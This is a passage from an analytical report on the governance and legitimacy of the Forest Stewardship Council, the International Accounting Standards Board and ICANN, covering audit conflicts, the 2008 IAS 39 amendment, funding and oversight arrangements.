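Equal representation caused part of this problem. A panel of members gives every side a seat, but all three panellists come from organisations with something at stake. Carstensen wanted to hire outside investigators and use more mediation to speed things up, but some campaigners feared that mediation would let companies off lightly.

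### The auditor's customer

The company under audit chooses and pays its certifier. A certifier that refuses too many certificates or asks for too many expensive changes risks losing customers to a more lenient competitor. Standards can slip without bribery if auditors who give companies the benefit of the doubt get more repeat business.

FSC's members raised the problem in 2017, when they passed a motion calling for a review of threats to the system's integrity. According to Earthsight, the report FSC then commissioned acknowledged that the payment relationship was a threat and recommended research into how widespread the damage was. When members discussed the report in 2021, FSC replied that changing the payment model could raise the cost of certification and put companies off, and the discussion ended there.

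FSC cites cost in its reply and doesn't dispute the conflict of interest. Cost is a reasonable concern, since a voluntary scheme that small forest owners can't afford protects less forest. But one middle option is for FSC to collect the fees and assign auditors itself. Companies would pay the same amount but couldn't choose a lenient firm. Accreditation by ASI doesn't remove the conflict, although it makes leniency riskier for auditors if ASI has enough staff to catch it.

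### Why campaigners left

Early criticism of the FSC was as much about the market as about forests. In *Challenges to Legitimacy at the Forest Stewardship Council*, Schepers and Forni (2010) examine how five problems affect the FSC's pragmatic and moral legitimacy: rival schemes, market access, the cost of certification, plantations and illegal logging. These two kinds of legitimacy match the first two of Black's grounds for acceptance. Schepers and Forni also note that the FSC had certified far more forest in rich countries than in poor ones, although much of the concern that led to its creation was about the tropics.

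Several environmental groups gave up their FSC membership. FERN, a European forest campaign group, left in 2011. Greenpeace International followed in 2018, saying that FSC no longer fulfilled its mandate to protect forests and human rights, though some national Greenpeace offices remained involved. Grant Rosoman, a Greenpeace adviser who had attended eight assemblies, explained the frustration in a 2017 commentary for Mongabay. He wrote that the economic chamber had begun to vote as a bloc and raised so many red cards that people called it the "red sea". It rejected motions without negotiating first, including one to publish maps of certified forests.

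The World Wide Fund for Nature (WWF) stayed and joined the board in 2020. It told Eco-Business that FSC was the only credible global forest certification system, but accepted that FSC needed to improve. Leaving and staying both make sense. A group that leaves stops lending its name to certificates it distrusts, but it also gives up its vote in the chamber most likely to demand stricter rules.

In 2020 Earthsight reported that IKEA had sold furniture made with FSC-certified wood that had been illegally felled in Ukraine, and it later made a similar case about Russian wood. In 2021 it organised an open letter with 33 other groups calling for systemic reform. The investigations show that audits missed serious cases at suppliers to IKEA, a founding member of FSC, where one would expect strong scrutiny. They can't show what share of certified wood is illegal, because investigators look where they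 suspect trouble.

Money and staff also affect influence, whatever the voting rules. A paper company can pay people to follow every working group, and a village next to its plantation usually can't. Graf (2024), in *The Forest Stewardship Council in Chile*, describes how campaigns linking Chilean activists to buyers in the United States and Europe pushed the big plantation companies to seek certification from the late 2000s. The companies did change how they worked, but Graf argues that over time they gained influence over FSC Chile and pushed critics out. The argument draws on 69 interviews and on visits to rural communities between 2016 and 2022. Graf found many of the experts through other interviewees, which can over-represent people who agree with one another, but made enough repeat visits to follow changes over several years.

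### Certifying companies that cleared forests

FSC generally refused to certify plantations on land that companies had cleared of natural forest after 1994. In October 2022 the assembly in Bali moved the cut-off date to the end of 2020. Companies that had cleared forest between those dates could qualify if they repaired the harm by restoring forest and compensating the communities affected.

Supporters argued that a permanent ban gave these companies no reason to repair anything. Opponents, led by the Rainforest Action Network, pointed to two Indonesian paper companies, Asia Pulp & Paper and Asia Pacific Resources International (APRIL). The network blamed them for clearing more than two million hectares of rainforest and feared that they would get the label back before they had really changed. Moving the date also weakens the new deadline, because a company that clears forest today has seen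 FSC relax its rule once and might expect it to do so again.

By Earthsight's own figures, 90 percent of the environmental chamber voted for the change, and many environmental groups were keener on it than the companies, although Earthsight presents it as a victory for the pulp and paper lobby. Rosoman had noticed something similar in 2017, when paper companies that already held certificates opposed giving their competitors a way back into the FSC. The chamber system is based on the assumption that companies share an interest, but their interests differed on this question.

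FSC cut ties with APRIL in 2013. According to FSC's *Asia Pacific Resources International Holdings Ltd. Group (APRIL)*, the two signed a remedy agreement in November 2023, but FSC suspended it in September 2025 after serious allegations of violence involving the company Toba Pulp Lestari. *Pulp and paper giant APRIL’s supplier choices put FSC remedy process* (Jong, 2026) reports that in May 2026 APRIL loosened its deforestation policy by moving the cut-off date for its suppliers from 2015 to the end of 2020, the date FSC had adopted. But FSC understood that APRIL also planned to buy from companies with reported clearing after 2020, and kept the suspension in place. Earthsight and the Indonesian group Auriga want FSC to end the process. Eco-Business' *Paper giant APRIL hires former FSC chief Kim Carstensen, eyes recertification* reports that APRIL has meanwhile hired Carstensen, who ran FSC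 when it negotiated the agreement with APRIL.

FSC also suspended Asia Pulp & Paper's remedy process in January 2025, but has since restarted it. FSC's *Stakeholders call for scaled up and accelerated remedy* attributes the restart to calls for faster restoration from participants at a forum in Jakarta. Campaigners called the restart premature and said it broke FSC's own policies. So far FSC has been willing to stop both processes when something went wrong, which counts against the view that the 2022 vote simply let companies back in. Verifying a company's claim that it has finished its repairs will be a harder test.

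### The 2025 assembly

Members met again in Panama City in October 2025. Of the 42 motions, 16 passed, 20 failed and 6 never came to a vote, according to *FSC General Assembly 2025*, an account by the head of a British certifier (Robinson, 2025).

FSC's *Motions Outcomes* lists every motion. Those that failed include one on the integrity of certification, one on the expertise and oversight of auditors, and one that would have tightened the remedy process. The motions that the assembly didn't reach include one to improve the handling of complaints. FSC shows the full details of motions only to members, so outsiders can't easily tell whether motions failed because they were badly written or because members opposed their aims.

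The remedy motion was the subject of an open campaign. Writing on behalf of Indonesia's forest concession holders, Soeprihanto (2025) argued in *Motion 28 at FSC General Assembly risks stalling remedy progress* that new requirements would hold back a process that was already working. In FSC's *The core challenge*, a collection of comments by African delegates, Babatunde Olarewaju complained that the campaign had shut down meaningful discussion. Vincent Istace of the agricultural company Olam Agri said in the same collection that the chambers had become silos and that the Congo Basin had only a small fraction of the votes despite its ecological importance. The split between North and South doesn't fix the Congo Basin's small share, because it divides the southern half of the votes with all other southern countries, including Brazil and Indonesia.

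Members also voted on a motion to create a fourth chamber, for Indigenous Peoples, but it failed. The motion had dropped off the agenda, and FSC's *Amendments to Section 5.2 of the Rules of Procedure* (2025) made an exception to the ban on late motions so that the assembly could consider it. A fourth chamber with the same powers as the others would have given Indigenous groups a veto over rules about their land, but it would also have made every future motion harder to pass.

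Kingfisher, the retail group that owns B&Q, proposed a digital system for tracing certified material. Companies would report each sale and the buyer would confirm it, so false claims should show up as volumes that don't match. The motion passed, but it calls only for a cost assessment and a roadmap with a target date of 2030, and doesn't yet oblige companies to use the system. That may be why it passed in a chamber that had narrowly rejected mandatory traceability three years earlier, in 2022.

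### What certification has changed in forests

About 160 million hectares of forest are now FSC-certified, down from about 200 million in 2020. Much of the fall followed FSC's decision in 2022 to stop trade in certified wood from Russia and Belarus. Robinson puts the current area at no more than 10 percent of the world's productive forest, although his total of 1.15 billion hectares implies about 14 percent.

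Certified area alone doesn't show whether certification changes anything. Well-run companies find it easiest to pass an audit, so certified forests might look better even if the audits had no effect. Good studies therefore compare certified forests with similar uncertified ones.

Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, matched villages in certified logging concessions in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, with similar villages in uncertified ones, and compared how the two groups changed between 2000 and 2008. They then subtracted a further difference to remove trends that would have separated the groups anyway. They estimated that certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points and the incidence of air pollution by 31 percent, but had no statistically significant effect on fires. It also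 increased perforation, meaning gaps inside otherwise intact forest, by 4 square kilometres on average. One of the three worked for WWF's American branch, though that doesn't explain the unfavourable result on perforation.

In a 2018 study of Mexico, Allen Blackman and colleagues also matched certified forests with similar uncertified ones and compared changes before and after certification, but they detected no effect on deforestation. There may still have been a small effect, which is hard to detect where deforestation is already low.

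*FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, published in *Nature* in 2024 by the Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts and colleagues, compares seven certified and seven uncertified logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo, using 1.3 million camera-trap photos of 55 mammal species. Mammals appeared more often in the certified concessions, and the difference was clearest for species heavier than 10 kilograms, including forest elephants and gorillas. Uncertified concessions had proportionally more rodents and other small animals.

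Hunting probably explains the difference. Logging roads let hunters into forests they couldn't reach before. Certified companies close old roads, ban the transport of wild meat, give workers other meat and run ranger patrols. The study compares concessions without measuring wildlife before certification, so some of the difference may predate it. But the pattern across species fits the hunting explanation well, because hunters prefer large animals.

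The findings differ partly because the studies measure different outcomes. A company can close its roads and save elephants without changing how many hectares of forest disappear, especially if farmers outside its control do most of the clearing. Conditions before certification matter too. Communities own many of Mexico's certified forests and already logged them under government permits, which probably left certification less to improve than in Kalimantan.

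All three studies compare certified logging with other logging. That is the right comparison if someone would log the forest anyway, as Zwerts argues is often the case, but it overstates the benefits of certification if certification makes logging profitable where companies would otherwise leave the forest alone. Three tropical regions also can't represent FSC as a whole, because much of its certified forest is in richer countries.

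### Competition with PEFC

FSC's main rival is the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which European forest owners founded in 1999 and which has more support from industry. PEFC endorses national schemes instead of applying one set of principles worldwide, and it grew by taking in existing schemes, including the main industry-backed ones in the United States and Canada. Many of these schemes began as management system standards, like ISO/IEC 42001, and set no fixed level of performance. PEFC now certifies more forest than FSC.

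Speare-Cole (2026), in *Tree-mendous defeat for greenwashing*, reports that Friends of the Earth challenged sustainability claims by PEFC's British arm. The group and the Malaysian think tank RimbaWatch had linked timber from a PEFC-endorsed scheme to deforestation and violations of Indigenous rights. Britain's advertising regulator took up the complaint, and PEFC agreed to revise the claims.

Competition from PEFC can give FSC reasons both to keep its rules strict and to relax them. FSC's reputation for strictness is its main advantage over PEFC, so weaker rules would leave companies with less reason to pay for an FSC certificate. But a company that finds FSC too demanding can switch to PEFC and still put a green label on its products, so its threat to leave is more believable when members debate a new rule.

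The dispute over intact forests shows how that threat works. In 2014 members voted to protect large areas of forest without roads or settlements. According to *FSC GA* (2025), a statement by the tropical timber association ATIBT, certified companies then had to set aside 80 percent of any such forest in their concessions. Some would have had to stop logging on more than half of their land, and several gave up certification. The stricter rule could therefore have reduced protection, since it no longer applied to companies that left. ATIBT represents the companies the rule restricted, but Zwerts, a member of the environmental chamber with no timber to sell, reached much the same conclusion.

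In 2025 Zwerts proposed replacing the fixed percentage with limits suited to each region and monitoring wildlife and forest condition. In Utrecht University's *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests*, he describes spending six months negotiating the text with Indigenous groups, unions, governments and WWF. The motion passed by an overwhelming majority. It is hard to say how much PEFC contributed to this, because a company in the Congo Basin can also drop FSC and go without any label.

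## The International Accounting Standards Board: private rules under public oversight

EU law requires listed companies to follow accounting standards written by a private board in London, the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whereas a company that dislikes FSC's rules can switch to PEFC or go without a label. The IASB's International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) determine what a company must report as income, debt or an asset, and at what value. Its parent is the IFRS Foundation, a non-profit corporation founded in 2001. According to the Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), more than 140 jurisdictions use the standards.

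Suppose a ladder maker rents its factory on a ten-year lease at £1 million a year. Before 2019 it could usually leave that commitment off its balance sheet and mention it only in the notes. The IASB's current standard on leases, IFRS 16, requires the company to report it as a debt, with a present value of about £7.7 million at an interest rate of 5 percent. The company looks more indebted, though its factory is the same, and a bank may be less willing to lend to it. Airlines used to keep many of their leased aircraft off their balance sheets, and Sir David Tweedie, who chaired the IASB until 2011, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee (2008) that he hoped to fly, before he died, in an aircraft that appeared on the airline's balance sheet.

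### How the text becomes law

The IASB can't oblige any country to use its standards. The EU chose to use them in Regulation 1606/2002, which has applied them to the group accounts of listed companies since 2005. The EU decides separately whether to adopt each new or amended standard, a step known as endorsement. The European Financial Reporting Advisory Group (EFRAG), a private body, first gives technical advice. A committee of national officials then votes, and the European Parliament and the member states can object before the Commission turns the text into a regulation. Among other tests, the standard must serve the European public good and allow a true and fair view of a company's finances.

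The EU rarely refuses a standard. In 2004 it left out parts of IAS 39, the standard on financial instruments such as bonds and loans, in what accountants call a "carve-out". In 2015 the Commission declined to start endorsing IFRS 14, a stopgap standard for utilities with regulated prices. The EU can also be slow to adopt a standard. The IASB finished IFRS 9, which replaced most of IAS 39, in 2014, and the EU adopted it in 2016.

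The EU can delete words from a standard but can't add any, as Tweedie told the MPs, so its power to change a standard is crude. If a standard bans a practice except under certain conditions, deleting the ban allows companies to follow the practice without meeting any conditions.

American companies report under US GAAP rather than IFRS, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) still has some power over the board. Since 2007, the SEC has let foreign companies listed in the United States report under IFRS without reconciling their figures to US GAAP, and it can withdraw this permission.

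### Experts, trustees and public authorities

The IASB had 12 members at the end of 2025. Its full size has been 14, and the foundation is reducing it to 10 by the end of 2028 to save money. Members come from accountancy, investment, regulation, universities and companies that prepare accounts. Full-time members give up outside employment. The foundation spent an average of £517,000 on each ordinary member of its boards in 2025, including benefits and employer taxes. Members vote as individuals, whereas at ISO the national bodies vote. Under the foundation's 2021 constitution, a standard needs eight votes, or nine if the board has 14 members.

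The foundation's trustees appoint the board, raise its money and check that it follows its own procedures, but are not involved in the technical content of its standards. Their chair, Erkki Liikanen, used to run Finland's central bank. Other trustees have worked for banks, industrial companies and finance ministries.

For its first eight years, no outside body oversaw the foundation's trustees. Tweedie told the MPs that the founders had copied the American arrangement, in which an independent board answers to trustees, but had no equivalent of the SEC to oversee them. Only Europeans were then using the standards in significant numbers, and the rest of the world wouldn't have accepted the European Commission in that role. Tweedie admitted that this was a flaw in the organisation's legitimacy.

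The Monitoring Board has filled the gap since 2009. Its members are the financial regulators of Japan, the United States, Britain, South Korea and Brazil, together with the European Commission, China's finance ministry and two representatives of IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators. It approves every trustee's appointment and reviews their performance. Tweedie described a mutual veto in which the public authorities and the trustees can each reject the other's candidates.

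The Monitoring Board therefore has power over appointments but very little over the content of standards. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that the board's founding memorandum forbids it from impairing the independence of standard-setting. A regulator who dislikes a draft can complain to the trustees and, over several years, help to replace them, but can't use the Monitoring Board to rewrite the draft. Endorsement, by contrast, lets the EU reject what the IASB writes but gives it no say over who sits on the IASB.

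The standards exist mainly for investors, but investors have few seats in some parts of the organisation. The Interpretations Committee, which answers questions about how to apply the standards, has 14 voting members. At the end of 2025, eight worked for companies that prepare accounts, five for accounting firms and one for a bank's research arm. *Suggestions for reforming the governance of global accounting standards* (2011) proposed adding investor representatives to the Monitoring Board, which still consists only of public authorities.

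### Expertise as a claim to authority

Richardson and Eberlein (2011) found in *Legitimating Transnational Standard-Setting* that the IASB initially relied on technical competence for its credibility. That is reasonable given how difficult its standards are. David Tweedie, its first chair, joked that anyone who understood IAS 39 hadn't read it properly. But competence alone doesn't explain why these particular experts should decide how much debt a company in Nigeria or France must report.

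When MPs asked where the board got its authority, Michael Izza, who led the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, pointed out that 113 countries had adopted the standards. That is evidence of sociological legitimacy but weaker evidence of normative legitimacy, since a country may adopt a standard mainly because its trading partners have.

Paul Boyle, who ran Britain's accounting regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, compared the board with a central bank, where politicians set the objective and independent experts make the decisions and then account for them. The comparison is attractive because governments have a short-term interest in flattering accounts, just as they have in low interest rates. But a central bank usually gets its objective from a legislature, while the IASB gets its objective from a constitution that its own trustees maintain.

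### From agenda to review

The IASB's procedures give it some of the legitimacy that expertise can't. Its due process for setting a standard has several steps, and the standard on leases went through all of them.

| Step | What the board does | Leases |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | It asks the public about every five years what to work on, and votes on new projects. | Added in 2006 |
| Discussion paper | It sets out the problem and possible answers. | March 2009 |
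| Exposure draft | It publishes a complete draft, normally with at least 120 days for comments. | August 2010, and again in May 2013 |
| Redeliberation | It goes through the comments in public meetings and changes the draft. | 2010 to 2015 |
| Standard | It votes, and publishes the text with its reasons and any dissents. | January 2016, in force from 2019 |
| Post-implementation review | It asks how the standard works in practice, once companies have used it for some time. | Request for comments in June 2025 |

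Simpler projects can skip the discussion paper. The board took the unusual step of issuing a second exposure draft on leases after the first drew nearly 800 comment letters, many of them hostile. A project of this size can take a decade before any company has to change its accounts.

When the board issues a major standard, it also publishes an analysis of likely effects and a feedback statement explaining why it accepted or rejected the main objections. It first published both in January 2008. ISO's committees must also answer comments, but the IASB debates its answers in public meetings, using papers that anyone can read beforehand. The IASB has more of what Schmidt calls throughput legitimacy than any of the bodies discussed so far.

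Anyone who thinks the board has broken its procedures can complain to the trustees' Due Process Oversight Committee. In 2025 the committee considered correspondence about a forthcoming standard for companies with regulated prices and concluded that the board had met its due process requirements. The committee doesn't judge the quality of a standard, so a company that objects to a standard's content has to persuade the board itself or the governments that endorse its work.

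### Eleven days in October 2008

The financial crisis tested this procedure. IAS 39 required banks to report assets held for trading at fair value, which usually means the current market price, and to count any fall as a loss. By autumn 2008 the markets for many of these assets had almost stopped working. US GAAP let banks move such assets, in rare circumstances, into a category not valued at market prices. IAS 39 didn't allow this, and European banks complained that this gave their American competitors an advantage.

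| Date in 2008 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 October | The leaders of France, Germany, Italy and Britain call for an end to any disadvantage for European banks in accounting rules. |
| 7 October | EU finance ministers ask for a solution by the end of the month and welcome the Commission's readiness to act. |
| 9 October | The trustees, meeting in Beijing, unanimously let the IASB suspend its due process. |
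| 13 October | The IASB amends IAS 39 without consulting anyone outside a small circle. |
| 14 October | EFRAG recommends endorsement. |
| 15 October | The member states vote unanimously in favour, and the Commission adopts the change. |

The Commission's press release, reprinted in Mondo Visione's *Accounting Standards* (2008), praised the "record time". Charlie McCreevy, the commissioner responsible, had himself put pressure on the board. According to Tweedie, McCreevy said in a speech that he had legislation ready for a new carve-out, and the board knew which words it would remove. Stephen Haddrill of the Association of British Insurers told the MPs that the French government was pressing the Commission, as the French financial community had in the earlier dispute over IAS 39, though he could only guess at the motive.

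According to IAS Plus' *Meeting of the IASC Foundation Trustees* (2008), one observer's notes from Beijing, Tweedie was still suggesting a one-week comment period on 9 October. On 13 October the board discussed an eight-day period but decided against it, and instead checked its wording with the American standard-setter, the SEC and the large accounting firms. At the Beijing meeting, the trustees had just suspended the board's normal procedure when they also approved a new edition of the Due Process Handbook that added steps to it.

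Suppose a bank held a bond that was worth €96 million on 1 July and €80 million on 30 September. Under the old rule, it had to report a loss of €16 million for the quarter. The amendment let it move the bond to the other category and backdate the move to 1 July, at €96 million. It then reported no loss for the quarter unless it had reason to think the borrower wouldn't pay. It still had to disclose the market value in the notes, so a careful reader could work out the €16 million loss.

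Of 219 European banks that reported under IFRS, about a third used the change extensively in their 2008 accounts. On average, they moved 3.9 percent of total assets, more than their entire equity. This allowed them to avoid large losses and report higher profits.

### Caving in, or choosing the lesser harm

MPs put the words "spineless" and "caved in" to Tweedie at the hearing in November. Investors were the angriest critics. Charles Cronin of the CFA Institute (2008), an association of investment professionals, said 79 percent of its EU members who answered an overnight survey opposed relaxing fair value. Liz Murrall, who spoke for fund managers, read out a message from one who said investors didn't want to put money into banks because they didn't believe the banks had admitted all their losses. If many investors thought this way, an amendment meant to help banks may have made it harder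 for them to raise capital.

Tweedie defended the amendment by arguing that the carve-out would have been much worse, because it would have let banks move assets without restrictions or disclosure, and even at the original purchase price. He also expected the Americans to abandon global standards if Europe rewrote them again. The trustees of the IASC Foundation (renamed the IFRS Foundation in 2010) made the same case in *Meeting the Public Accountability Challenge* (2009). Russell Picot of HSBC welcomed the amendment itself because it removed a difference from the American rules and spared banks unnecessary write-downs.

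The defence is convincing about the choice the board faced that week, because the threat was specific and the EU had carried out a similar one in 2004. But giving in also showed governments that threats work. On 27 October the Commission wrote again with three more demands, to be met before the banks' year-end accounts. Tweedie told the MPs that he had considered resigning, and that people in the United States now asked whether he ran a European body. Other countries were also upset, because their parliaments were suddenly asked to approve a change they had known nothing about.

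Haste also caused errors. Compliance Week reported that the amendment did not make clear how banks should treat derivatives inside some of the assets they moved. The board had to propose a correction, this time with a comment period. It also had to clarify the date from which the amendment applied. Tweedie blamed the second mistake on the lack of consultation. The most practical argument for due process is that it lets outsiders spot such errors.

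The episode doesn't fit the pattern Büthe and Mattli found, in which influence comes from early information and a united national position. European banks got what they wanted late and in a hurry, through governments that could refuse to endorse the result.

### What changed afterwards

The trustees had already proposed the Monitoring Board, which appears to be the main reform, in November 2007, according to IAS Plus' *IASCF proposals for a monitoring group, enlarged IASB* (2008). The crisis then made it more urgent. Members of the European Parliament doubted its value until its role and powers were clarified, according to Parltrack, a website that tracks EU legislation.

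The foundation also responded more directly by changing its rules on consultation. The IASB can now shorten a comment period to less than 30 days only in exceptional circumstances and with the approval of three-quarters of the trustees, and it can't skip the period altogether. The trustees were unanimous in 2008, so only the ban on skipping consultation would have stopped them, and a comment period of a few days might have been enough to comply.

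The board also behaved differently when the next demands arrived. It held public round tables in London, the United States and Tokyo, and agreed with its American counterpart to make future changes together, so that nobody could play the two boards off against each other. After the hearing, Tweedie told reporters that the board wouldn't let anyone rush it again, according to Accountancy Age's *Tweedie nearly quit after fair value change* (2008). British companies, auditors and investors backed him in an open letter published in the Financial Times, *Due process, independence and global standards* (2008).

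None of this changed the EU's power to carve out text. Haddrill had suggested giving the board some international legal standing, so that governments could take objections to a judicial process instead of rejecting the standard. The foundation remains a private corporation, protected from another ultimatum mostly because a carve-out would also be awkward for Europe.

### Who pays

In the early years the chair of the trustees asked large companies for donations. Some gave substantial amounts, and Boyle told the MPs that this had led to accusations of buying influence. The foundation then began asking each country for a share of the costs roughly in line with the size of its economy. Britain's share was about £700,000 a year in 2008. The Financial Reporting Council collected it through a levy on listed companies, none of which paid more than about £2,000. Payments that small gave no company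 much influence, and the companies couldn't threaten the board by withholding them.

Other countries have been slower to follow. Contributions are still voluntary, and the foundation's list of funders for 2025 covers only about 30 jurisdictions. The foundation now also supports a second board, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which it created in 2021 to write standards for reporting on climate and similar risks. It keeps the two boards' funding separate.

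| Source of income, 2025 | IASB | ISSB |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictions, including national levies | £13.5m (48%) | £14.3m (38%) |
| Licences, publications and other sales | £12.2m (43%) | £14.4m (38%) |
| Philanthropic foundations | under £0.1m | £6.6m (17%) |
| Companies, accounting firms and others | £2.6m (9%) | £2.5m (7%) |
| Total | £28.3m | £37.8m |

Sales make the IASB less dependent on donors, but they also give the foundation a reason to guard its copyright. The largest accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, each gave $865,652 in 2025, and they also pay licence fees. Together with a few smaller international firms, they provided about 9 percent of all contributions. Auditors have a stake in the standards because they must check accounts against them and may have to defend their work in court. Some countries' contributions also come from very few donors. India's whole contribution,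 £76,205, came from Tata Steel, whose chief financial officer is a trustee.

The trustees' distance from technical decisions offers some protection, and donors this size couldn't easily dictate a standard. The greater risk is probably that the board avoids offending a funder it can't replace. *The legitimacy of IFRS* (2016) found that the IASB depended on the international accounting firms, the European Commission and the G8 countries for its financial viability. The Commission gave £2.6 million in 2025. It can withhold that money, and it can also refuse a standard and help choose the trustees.

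### The SEC's warning

In a speech in Paris in September 2025, SEC chair Paul Atkins threatened to reconsider the SEC's 2007 decision to let foreign companies use IFRS without reconciling their accounts to US GAAP. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies’ Accounting Flexibility* (2025) reports his concern that work on climate reporting could divert resources from accounting standards. The SEC might review the decision if the IASB didn't get "full, stable funding", according to the law firm Linklaters' briefing *SEC Could Reconsider Whether Non-U.S. IFRS Issuers Must Reconcile to U.S. GAAP*. Foreign companies might then have to reconcile their accounts again, at considerable expense.

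The SEC had some grounds for raising the subject. In 2007 it had named the IASB's governance and stable funding as important considerations, and the foundation's finances were weak. In November 2025 the foundation's managing director, Michel Madelain, expected a loss of £5 million for the year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Accounting Rulemaker Set to Lose $6.5 Million, Needs New Funding* (2025). But the United States contributes little to the stability that Atkins demanded. The American funders on the foundation's 2025 list are charities, companies and a professional association, and none is a government body.

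Atkins also sits on the Monitoring Board, which public authorities created to oversee the foundation. He could raise his concerns there, but threatening foreign companies' access to American investors put more pressure on the foundation. McCreevy had made a similar threat in 2008, before the Monitoring Board existed. Governments seem to regard their seats on the board as adding to the leverage they already have.

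The foundation ended 2025 with a surplus of £1.3 million instead of a loss. It had cut its staff from 369 to 321, left posts empty and awarded no pay rises, and the trustees had waived their fees. Some contributions for 2024 had also arrived late. By the foundation's own allocation of costs, the IASB ran a deficit of £1.4 million and the ISSB a surplus of £2.5 million. These figures don't support the idea that accounting money was subsidising the sustainability board that year. But they depend partly on how the foundation divides the cost of shared staff, and they don't measure how much of the leadership's attention that board takes up.

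The ISSB's position looked less secure for 2027, because £8.1 million of its start-up funding was due to run out during 2026. The foundation has since approved five-year plans for both boards. ESG Today's *IFRS Foundation Approves 5-Year Operating and Financing Plan for ISSB* reports that the ISSB now has commitments that should carry it through to 2031, and that the foundation will open another office for it in Geneva. These commitments make it less likely that the ISSB will need the IASB's money, but they do not make governments pay for the accounting standards they use. Persuading more governments to pay is still a priority in IFRS Foundation (2026), an account of the trustees' March meeting.

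### Better rules or better policing

The foundation says that its standards make it cheaper for companies to raise money. Economists have tested this by comparing market liquidity, or how easily shares trade, before and after a country adopts IFRS. If accounts become more informative, traders have less reason to worry that the other side knows more than they do, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrows.

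Daske, Hail, Leuz and Verdi (2008), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting around the World*, compared more than 3,100 companies in 26 countries that had to switch to IFRS with companies in countries that hadn't adopted it. Market liquidity improved by roughly 3 to 6 percent on average. The study found a fall in companies' cost of capital only when it assumed that investors had reacted before the official adoption date. The benefits appeared only in countries with strong legal enforcement and in those where companies had good reasons to be open with investors.

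Shares in companies that had already adopted IFRS by choice became easier to trade when IFRS became compulsory for other companies, even though the rules the early adopters followed hadn't changed. Investors may have found their accounts more useful once competitors reported in the same way. But many countries had also tightened enforcement at about the same time, so Daske and colleagues warned against attributing the whole improvement to the standards.

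Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013) tried to separate the two explanations in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, using quarterly data from 35 countries for 2001 to 2009. Across all the countries that adopted IFRS, the switch had little effect on liquidity. The gains were almost entirely limited to Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Britain, which had also substantially changed how they enforced accounting rules. Countries that adopted IFRS without such changes saw little benefit, even if their legal systems were already strong. Companies that came under stricter enforcement without switching to IFRS at the same time gained about as much as those that experienced both changes.

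That last comparison is the strongest evidence that enforcement mattered more than the new standards themselves. It isn't conclusive, because a government that tightens enforcement may be improving other things that the data don't capture. Liquidity is also only one possible benefit, since a company with subsidiaries in twenty countries may save a good deal by using one set of rules. Still, the IASB has no inspectors and can't fine anyone, and the gains in liquidity seem to depend mostly on the national regulators who check whether companies follow the rules.

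## ICANN: what replaced government oversight of internet names

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California non-profit founded in 1998, coordinates the internet's system of names and the top level of its numbering. While the IASB gained public overseers in 2009, ICANN lost its only one in 2016, when the US government let its contract with ICANN end and ICANN's own participants took over checking its board.

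Suppose a customer types in a ladder shop's .com address. If the customer's network has no record of where the site is, it gets the location of the .com directory from a root server, then looks up the shop in that directory. All the root servers copy one list, the root zone, which has more than 1,400 endings. ICANN decides which new generic endings join the list and who runs them. Anyone can set up a directory for an ending that isn't on the list, but almost no computers will use it.

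ICANN's other rules bind people through contracts. The company that runs a generic ending, called a registry, signs a contract with ICANN, and so do the registrars that sell names to the public. Registrars must pass some of the rules on to their customers, so the ladder shop has agreed, probably without reading it, to a procedure that lets a panel give its domain name to a trademark owner. Most country endings, such as .de, are outside these contracts. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022) bar it from regulating what websites contain, beyond its narrow mission, and state that it holds no regulatory authority from any government. ICANN hardly needs such authority, because a registry outside the root zone has practically no customers, whereas a factory that ignores an ISO standard can still sell a few ladders.

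### The American contract

The US government paid for much of the early internet, and its contractors maintained the root zone. When it chose ICANN to take over, it first reviewed the new organization's bylaws. According to a notice from the agency in charge, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 1998), ICANN submitted revised bylaws after the agency raised specific concerns.

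From 2000, ICANN managed the root zone under an unpaid contract with NTIA. ICANN checked each request for a change, NTIA authorised it, and Verisign, the company that runs .com, edited the file. NTIA could give ICANN's work to another organisation. In March 2012 it cancelled a tender because no bid met its requirements, and ICANN won the contract only after bidding again.

Other governments objected to one state holding this position alone. In principle, the United States could have blocked a change to another country's ending or removed the ending. At the United Nations summits on the information society in 2003 and 2005, countries including Brazil, China and Iran wanted to end the American role, and some wanted an intergovernmental body to take over. The 2005 summit agreed that governments should have an equal role in internet governance but left ICANN's arrangements unchanged. In 2013,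 Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance revived the argument, although the surveillance didn't depend on the root zone.

In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would give up the contract, provided that no government or intergovernmental organisation took its place. Senator Ted Cruz and other opponents warned that authoritarian states would gain influence over the internet. Four American states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge turned them down on 30 September 2016, and the contract ended the next day.

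### The Empowered Community

Participants in ICANN had used the two years in between to demand something in return. CircleID's *A Proposal for Creation of “Community Veto” Process* (2015) argued for a veto over the board's main decisions and a power to recall directors, because the community had no real power at the time. The final design included both, in the form of a separate legal association called the Empowered Community. Its five members are groups that already existed within ICANN:

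- the Address Supporting Organization (ASO), for the regional bodies that hand out internet addresses
- the Country Code Names Supporting Organization (ccNSO), for the managers of country endings
- the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), for registries, registrars, other businesses and non-commercial users
- the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), for individual internet users
- the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), for governments

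The association formally appoints every director except the president, but it must accept the people the nominating bodies choose. A Nominating Committee picks eight of the sixteen voting directors, and four of the five groups pick seven. The GAC picks none, and no government official can be a director. The association can use its other powers only if three or four groups support doing so and no more than one objects.

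| Power | Groups that must support it |
|---|---|
| Reject a change to an ordinary bylaw | 3 |
| Approve a change to a fundamental bylaw | 3 |
| Start a community request for reconsideration or an independent review | 3 |
| Remove a director whom the Nominating Committee picked | 3 |
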